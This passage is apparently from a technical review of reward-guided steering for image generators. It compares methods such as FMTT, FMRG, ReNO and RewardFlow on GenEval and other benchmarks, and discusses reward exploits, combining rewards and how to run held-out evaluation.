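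Steering for longer with this shortcut makes the results much less varied. In the Gaussian example with λ = σ = 1, the tilted distribution keeps 33% of the variance, the exact solution to Huang and colleagues' problem keeps 6%, and the shortcut keeps 0.2%. The shortcut never moves the mean past the reward's peak, but a sharper look-ahead doesn't prevent a loss of diversity. Huang and colleagues therefore stop guiding early and let the flow map finish the image. They prove that a suitable stopping time restores the variance of the exact solution.

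Both papers report GenEval as a held-out measure. The seen reward was a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and a CLIP score, while GenEval relies on an object detector. Both used flow maps distilled from FLUX.1-dev, though not the same one:

| Method | GenEval, Sabour and colleagues | Network calls | GenEval, Huang and colleagues | Network calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow map, unsteered | 0.62 | 16 | 0.668 | 8 |
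| Flow map, best-of-n | 0.73 | 128 | 0.758 | 128 |
| ReNO | 0.71 | 1,280 | 0.716 | 58 |
| FMTT | 0.79 | 1,400 | 0.771 | 1,400 |
| FMTT with the average look-ahead | 0.75 | 350 | – | – |
| FMTT with a four-step diffusion look-ahead | 0.75 | 1,400 | – | – |
| FMRG | – | – | 0.770 | 20 |
| FMRG | – | – | 0.800 | 100 |

Every steering method raised GenEval well above the unsteered flow map, so the gains generalised to a metric unlike the seen rewards. Best-of-n again accounted for most of the improvement. FMTT beat it by 0.06 in the first paper but by only 0.013 in the second, where FMTT used eleven times as many network calls. The flow map's advantage over the other two look-aheads, 0.04, is no larger than the difference between the two papers' unsteered scores. The second run of FMTT was also not fully independent, because Boffi co-wrote both papers.

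FMRG at 100 calls had the highest score in its comparison. Huang and colleagues report that stopping guidance a quarter of the way through sampling improved GenEval at every computing budget, and that guiding to the end produced visible artefacts. This is held-out evidence that longer steering does harm. But if they used those GenEval results to choose the stopping time, GenEval was no longer fully held out for the final score.

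A variant of FMRG skips the backward pass through the flow map and directly applies the reward's gradient for the predicted image. It scored 0.766 at 100 calls, compared with 0.800 for the full version. Huang and colleagues explain that passing the gradient through the flow map removes directions that lead away from the images the generator can produce. This fits the control experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where gradient steps on the finished image transferred poorly to ImageReward.

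Sabour and colleagues also tested FMTT on UniGenBench++, a benchmark of 600 prompts. The seen reward was a vision-language model called Skywork-VL Reward, and a fine-tuned version of the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B judged the results. With 256 candidates or parallel images, the overall scores were:

| Method | Held-out score | Network calls |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, unsteered | 61.78 | 180 |
| FLUX.1-dev, best-of-n | 73.75 | 11,520 |
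| FMTT with the average look-ahead | 72.90 | 11,520 |
| FMTT with a one-step flow map | 74.86 | 3,840 |
| FMTT with a two-step flow map | 75.55 | 6,720 |

The gradient did not improve on selection alone when the look-ahead was blurry. With the flow map, FMTT scored one to two points higher than best-of-n and made far fewer network calls. Both the reward and the judge are vision-language models asked about the same prompts, so they are less independent of each other than a preference model and an object detector are. Neither benchmark table lists the seen reward, so we cannot calculate transfer.

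The flow map in FMTT and FMRG gives one fixed ending for each noisy image, while the h-function averages over many. *Diamond Maps* (2026) and the method behind the ImageNet study's sampler use random flow maps, which can return a different sharp ending on each draw. According to Huang and colleagues, these methods make tilted sampling more practical, but they need several draws and either a newly trained network or an estimate that takes more compute. Undamped guidance still failed in Dandapanthula and Boffi's FLUX tests, which used Diamond Maps for the look-aheads. In the Gaussian example, even perfect random look-aheads do not remove the one-particle error.

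### Mistakes in the reward

Computing the h-function exactly would remove all of these sampling errors but, as the earlier exploit example showed, not the errors in the reward itself. It could even lead to more exploits. In the example of the one-in-a-million distant mode, eight particles would miss the mode whether its images were excellent or worthless. Exact guidance would steer towards it in both cases, because the average contains only the seen reward. The plug-in estimate misses distant modes, so it gives some accidental protection against rare exploits.

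Sabour and colleagues show a mistake of this sort that a sharper look-ahead can't fix. They asked for an analog clock showing exactly 4:45 and used a vision-language model's answer to "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?" as the reward. The search produced a clock with "4:45" written on its face, and the model gave it a high score. The look-ahead predicted the picture well enough, but a wrong picture could still score well on that question.

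They first tried a longer question that ruled out such tricks. This worked when the question had a few conditions, but with four or more the search got stuck on poor images. Splitting the question into three worked better. The new reward added up the answers to whether the hour hand pointed between 4 and 5, whether the minute hand pointed at 9, and whether the second hand pointed at 12. With that reward, the search produced clocks whose hands showed the right time.

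## Steering by several rewards at once

Sabour and colleagues fixed the clock by replacing one question with three, because an image that passes one question for the wrong reason can still fail another. Many steering methods apply the same idea by combining several reward models. Models with different designs and training data should make different mistakes, so an image that exploits one reward should score poorly on the others, and steering by all of them together should stop favouring it.

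### Sums, ranks and minimums

A procedure can turn several scores into one in different ways. A weighted sum multiplies each reward by a weight and adds the results:

R(x) = w₁r₁(x) + … + wₘrₘ(x)

Combining rewards first requires a common unit, such as standard deviations over unsteered images. Rank averaging sorts a batch of candidates by each reward, then averages each image's ranks. Taking the minimum scores each image by its lowest standardised reward.

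In an invented example, three rewards score three candidates, in standard deviations above the unsteered mean:

| Candidate | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C | Average score | Average rank | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.10 | 2.33 | 0.0 |
| Good | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| Exploit of A | 6.0 | −0.5 | −0.7 | 1.60 | 2.33 | −0.7 |

An equally weighted sum selects the exploit, although B and C both score it below the ordinary image. The minimum selects the good image, however high A scores the exploit. The average rank also selects the good image, because first place counts the same whatever the margin.

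Averaging ranks protects less well in a large batch. Among 100 candidates, an image that comes first on two rewards and last on the third has an average rank of 34, so it beats an image that comes 35th on all three. Ranks also require a batch to sort, so they suit selection better than gradient methods. With the minimum, one wrongly low score is enough to rule out a good image, and gradient ascent follows only the lowest reward at that moment. None of the methods below uses a minimum.

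### The verifier ensemble

Ma and colleagues combined the Aesthetic Score, CLIPScore and ImageReward by their average rank, with equal weights. They tested this ensemble on FLUX.1-dev with the same DrawBench prompts and 96 candidates as the single rewards:

| Measure | Unsteered | Best single reward | Ensemble | Ensemble, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 5.79 | 6.38 | 6.06 | 6.06 |
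| CLIPScore | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| ImageReward | 0.97 | 1.58 | 1.41 | 1.45 |
| Gemini grade | 84.29 | 87.09 | 88.18 | 87.78 |

Selection by the ensemble produced a smaller gain on each seen reward than selection by that reward alone, 46% as much in Aesthetic Score and 72% as much in ImageReward. On the Gemini grade, the only held-out measure in the table, the ensemble scored higher than selection by any of the three single rewards.

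The ensemble may have blocked exploits, but a simpler explanation predicts nearly the same numbers. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, choosing by a sum of standardised rewards changes any measure by

gain = (g₁ + … + gₘ) / s

Here gᵢ is the gain on that measure from choosing by reward i alone, and s is the standard deviation of the sum. For three uncorrelated rewards, s is √3, or 1.73. With the transfers estimated earlier as the correlations, s is about 1.84. The three single rewards raised the Gemini grade by 1.75, 1.86 and 2.80 points, a total of 6.41. The ensemble should therefore raise it by 6.41/1.84, or 3.5 points, and the actual gain was 3.9 points.

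The last column of the table comes from this formula, which treats averaging ranks as equivalent to adding standardised scores. The formula assumes a joint Gaussian distribution, which contains no exploits, yet its predictions are close. The ensemble therefore probably did well because each reward captures a different part of what Gemini grades. There is no evidence in the results that the ensemble stopped exploits, which are likely to be rare among 96 ordinary samples.

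On T2I-CompBench, the ensemble did worse than ImageReward alone in all six categories:

| Seen reward | Colour | Shape | Texture | Position | Number | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.769 | 0.519 | 0.629 | 0.243 | 0.617 | 0.360 |
| ImageReward | 0.830 | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.315 | 0.679 | 0.381 |
| Ensemble | 0.820 | 0.596 | 0.720 | 0.304 | 0.662 | 0.375 |

In each category, the ensemble kept between 71% and 85% of the gain from steering by ImageReward alone. It kept about the same share of the gain in ImageReward score on DrawBench. Ma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the Aesthetic Score, which ignores the prompt. Adding rewards can therefore reduce the gain just by diluting the reward that suits the task.

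They also varied the search budget with a smaller generator, PixArt-Σ. As total computation rose roughly 40-fold over three settings, the Gemini grade rose from 84.67 to 85.62 and then 86.95, along with the three seen rewards, so the ensemble did not over-optimise in this range.

### ReNO

Gradient methods can optimise a combined reward much more strongly than selection can. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) optimised the starting noise against HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and a CLIP score together. It used one-step generators because gradients passed back through many steps can explode or vanish. ReNO took 20 to 50 seconds per image, compared with 10 to 40 minutes for earlier noise-optimisation methods.

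Each of about 50 steps moves the noise ε uphill on

K(ε) + λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + λ₃r₃ + λ₄r₄, where K(ε) = (d − 1) log|ε| − |ε|²/2

K is, up to a constant, the log probability that d Gaussian values have a combined length of |ε|, so it penalises only unusual lengths. For noise of typical length with 16,384 values, the shift of 6 units discussed for DNO lowers K by only about 0.02. Protection against exploits therefore has to come mostly from the limited number of steps, the cap on gradient size and the mixture of rewards.

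Eyring and colleagues expected the mixture to help because the reward models were trained on different prompts and preferences. They also note that PickScore and HPSv2 share a CLIP design and size, and with the CLIP score, three of the four rewards use CLIP networks.

ReNO's evaluation used GenEval and T2I-CompBench, neither of which was part of the objective. Scores rose by more than 20% in some cases. In user studies, people preferred ReNO's images nearly twice as often as those of SDXL, and about as often as those of an 8-billion-parameter version of Stable Diffusion 3. Comparisons with another generator don't isolate the effect of steering, because the generators also differ.

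Later work has confirmed the gain on GenEval but found cheaper or stronger alternatives. In the two flow-map studies, best-of-n with the same kinds of reward scored slightly higher than ReNO. Susladkar, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *RewardFlow*, compared ReNO with their own method on three generators:

| Generator | Unsteered GenEval | ReNO | RewardFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α DMD | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
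| Flux | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Qwen Image | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

ReNO's gain shrank from 0.14 on the weakest generator to 0.02 on the strongest. The category scores for Qwen Image average 0.80, 0.83 and 0.87, lower than the published overall scores in the last row, but the methods rank in the same order.

### RewardFlow

RewardFlow pushes the image along the gradient of the combined reward during sampling and adds fresh noise at each step. For text-to-image generation, it uses five rewards. Three measure how well the image, or regions of it, match phrases from the prompt. The fourth is HPSv2, and the fifth depends on how confidently a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gives the right answer to a question about the image. GPT-5 extracts the phrases and writes the question and answer before sampling begins.

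The method standardises each reward by its running mean and standard deviation, then recomputes the weights at every step. Leaving aside an extra stage that combines the phrases, the weight of reward i is proportional to

exp(β(τᵢ + aδᵢ + bhᵢ))

Here τᵢ depends on the kind of request, hᵢ depends on the stage of sampling, and δᵢ is how far the reward has fallen since the previous step, or 0 if it has risen. The constants β, a and b control how strongly the weights respond.

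The δ term shifts weight toward a reward that is falling, which makes the sum behave slightly more like a minimum. But because the term depends on whether a reward is falling, not on its level, a reward that starts low and stays low gets no extra weight.

GenEval scores images with an object detector, unlike most of the rewards in the objective. On Flux, its score for placing objects correctly rose from 0.18 to 0.39, compared with 0.21 for ReNO. Colour, shape and texture scores on T2I-CompBench also improved, but they come from a BLIP model that answers questions about each object. The objective includes another question-answering model, so the two could share errors. T2I-CompBench's spatial score uses a detector, and on Flux it rose from 0.26 to 0.33, compared with 0.29 for ReNO. At least part of the improvement therefore carries over to a different kind of scoring model. Comparing against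 best-of-n with the same five rewards would show how much the sampler contributes beyond the choice of rewards.

In an image-editing experiment, Susladkar and colleagues added six rewards one at a time: the five above and a measure of whether the intended object changed. The score for how well the whole edited picture matched the target prompt rose from 19.33 with one reward to 29.78 with six. Replacing the changing weights with fixed ones lowered it only to 29.02, which suggests that the choice of rewards mattered far more than the weighting schedule.

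They also plot the six rewards during sampling and take their joint rise as evidence against overfitting to any one of them. The curves are evidence against an exploit that raises one reward at the expense of the rest, but they can't reveal one that raises all six, because none of them was held out.

### Sample Reward Soups

People may want different balances between rewards, and trying many sets of weights takes a lot of computation. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Reward Soups*, reduce this cost for rewards that may have no usable gradient. At each denoising step, their method adds 30 random perturbations zₙ to the predicted mean μ of the next image, scores the results through the look-ahead and estimates the direction of improvement:

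g = (f(μ + √β z₁) z₁ + … + f(μ + √β z₃₀) z₃₀) / (30√β)

Here f is the reward and β is the variance of the step. Perturbations with higher scores pull the estimate toward themselves.

The method runs one image for each reward alone and estimates that reward's direction there. For an image steered by a weighted sum, it mixes these directions:

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂

A correction term accounts for the distance between the images. They all start from the same noise, so the approximation is good early on and becomes poor as they drift apart. After 20 of the 50 steps, the method therefore evaluates the weighted sum directly for each image. For six sets of weights, the method cut reward evaluations per prompt from 15,000 to 10,200 and the time from 28.8 to 21.1 minutes.

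The shortcut saves computation but aims at an ordinary weighted sum, so its results help to show how such sums generalise. Yao and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 by the Aesthetic Score and one other reward, and recorded two scores outside the objective:

| Other reward | Held-out score | Unsteered | Aesthetic weight 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small JPEG file | CLIP score | 0.2589 | 0.2692 | 0.2735 | 0.2549 | 0.2532 |
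| Small JPEG file | HPSv2 | 0.2731 | 0.2401 | 0.2581 | 0.2680 | 0.2673 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP score | 0.2574 | 0.2571 | 0.2591 | 0.2445 | 0.2324 |
| HPSv2 | PickScore | 0.2190 | 0.2300 | 0.2277 | 0.2189 | 0.2142 |
| PickScore | CLIP score | 0.2574 | 0.2625 | 0.2562 | 0.2451 | 0.2238 |
| PickScore | HPSv2 | 0.2787 | 0.2878 | 0.2860 | 0.2762 | 0.2714 |

At an Aesthetic weight of 0.8, all six held-out scores were below the unsteered level, though PickScore was barely below it. A small share of a second reward did not prevent these drops.

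In the runs with HPSv2 and PickScore, the held-out preference score was highest when the Aesthetic Score had no weight, lower when the rewards were combined, and lowest when the Aesthetic Score was used alone. The CLIP score gives slightly more support for combining rewards, because it peaked at a weight of 0.4 in two of the three cases. Those peaks are small, and the published table has no error estimates.

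Yao and colleagues conclude that their method does not suffer from over-optimisation. Their figures compare well with those of the fine-tuned models they tested, one of which fell to a CLIP score of 0.1128 when steered by the Aesthetic Score alone. But in the JPEG runs, HPSv2 was below the unsteered level at every weight they tried. The gain on the objective therefore did not carry over to HPSv2, although, as in the JPEG tests of Null-TTA, the fall needn't reflect an error in any reward.

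### Fewer judges left

When a researcher adds a reward to the objective, a rise in that reward no longer says much about whether the images improved. The four methods leave different measures for judging their results:

| Method | How it combines rewards | Rewards in the objective | Measures outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier ensemble | Average rank | Aesthetic Score, CLIPScore, ImageReward | Gemini grade, T2I-CompBench |
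| ReNO | Weighted sum | HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward, CLIP score | GenEval, T2I-CompBench, people |
| Sample Reward Soups | Mixed directions, then weighted sum | Aesthetic Score and one other | CLIP score, and HPSv2 or PickScore |
| RewardFlow | Weighted sum with changing weights | Three matching scores, HPSv2, question answering | GenEval, T2I-CompBench |

Yao and colleagues also combined the Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 and PickScore in one objective, which left none of the study's preference models held out. They use example pictures to support their claim that images matched the prompt better in this experiment.

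A reward in the objective still has some value as a check. If its score falls while the total rises, that is a warning. Reporting each reward separately therefore reveals more than reporting only the sum.

Shared errors are harder to detect. Suppose each reward equals an image's true quality plus an error of variance 1, and the errors of any two rewards have correlation ρ. The error in the average of m rewards then has variance

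ρ + (1 − ρ)/m

With ρ = 0.5, four rewards reduce the variance to 0.625, and no number of rewards can reduce it below 0.5. Taking the minimum doesn't remove the shared part either, because an image that scores too high on every reward also has too high a minimum.

ReNO's objective contains HPSv2 and ImageReward, both of which the demographic study found to favour images of White people. Adding the two scores keeps that preference. It also means ImageReward can no longer serve as an outside check on HPSv2, as it did in the ImageNet study, where it was one of the measures that revealed HPSv2's failures, though including it in that study's objective might have prevented some of them.

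Images steered by many rewards can still be judged by detectors, people and newly trained reward models. The evidence from detectors is fairly good. ReNO and RewardFlow raised GenEval scores on all three generators, and the verifier ensemble raised the detector-based position score on T2I-CompBench from 0.243 to 0.304. These results show that the images match their prompts better, but they give almost no information about beauty or variety.

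A benchmark can include a reward that was used for steering, even if the benchmark itself was not optimised. T2I-CompBench's score for complex prompts averages the scores from a question-answering model, a detector and CLIPScore. Ma and colleagues' ensemble used CLIPScore for selection, so part of that score was not held out. A detector's score also stops being an independent test once it is optimised, as Passaro and colleagues did with GenEval.

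Human raters can judge more aspects of an image than a detector can, but small studies can't reliably detect small differences. With 100 comparisons on separate prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 5 percentage points. A true win rate of 60% is then two standard errors from chance, while a rate of 55% would need about 400 comparisons to be as far from chance. Raters can also share a bias with the rewards, since the rewards were trained on human choices.

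A newly trained reward is useful only if it doesn't share the old rewards' errors. Another CLIP network trained on the same preference data as PickScore would probably repeat many of PickScore's errors. A network trained on new comparisons that include steered images would have a better chance of avoiding them, because annotators could mark down the exploits that steering produces. The results for these four methods don't test this part of the reply.

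### What a sound evaluation would report

An evaluation can guard against most of these problems if it separates the data and judges used for tuning from those used for the final test:

1. Divide the prompts into a tuning set and a test set before steering.
2. Steer the tuning prompts at several strengths, starting from zero, and record every seen reward separately along with one held-out judge.
3. Fix a stopping rule from these curves, such as the strength at which the held-out judge peaks.
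4. Apply the rule unchanged to the test prompts, and score the results with a second judge of a different kind.
5. Repeat the whole procedure several times per prompt and measure diversity among the results.

Testing a single setting can't reveal over-optimisation. Curves over steering strength should extend past the intended setting, because over-optimisation may begin just beyond it. They should also include unsteered images and best-of-n with the same combined reward and computing time, to show whether an elaborate sampler was worth using.

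The stopping rule needs separate prompts because choosing the setting with the best score also selects for lucky errors. If five strengths were equally good and their measurements had independent errors, the best measured result would exceed the true value by 1.16 standard errors on average. HedgeTune is one way to set the strength for best-of-n, given held-out scores on the tuning images. The final test should then rely mainly on a different judge, such as human raters if ImageReward scores were used to set the strength.

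The evaluations of these methods mostly don't measure diversity. Ma and colleagues generated only one image for each DrawBench prompt, so we can't tell from the ensemble's higher grades whether its images were more or less varied. Yao and colleagues argue that their images are more diverse than those of the fine-tuned models, but they base this on example pictures rather than a measurement.

Methods that combine rewards can also be tested by removing one reward from the objective, steering by the rest, and recording whether the removed reward still rises. The code that Eyring and colleagues published for ReNO includes such a test on Parti-Prompts, another prompt collection. Repeating the test for every reward lets each serve as the held-out measure. Closely related rewards should be removed together, because if only PickScore is removed while HPSv2 stays, a rise in PickScore may reflect little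 more than their shared design and similar training data.
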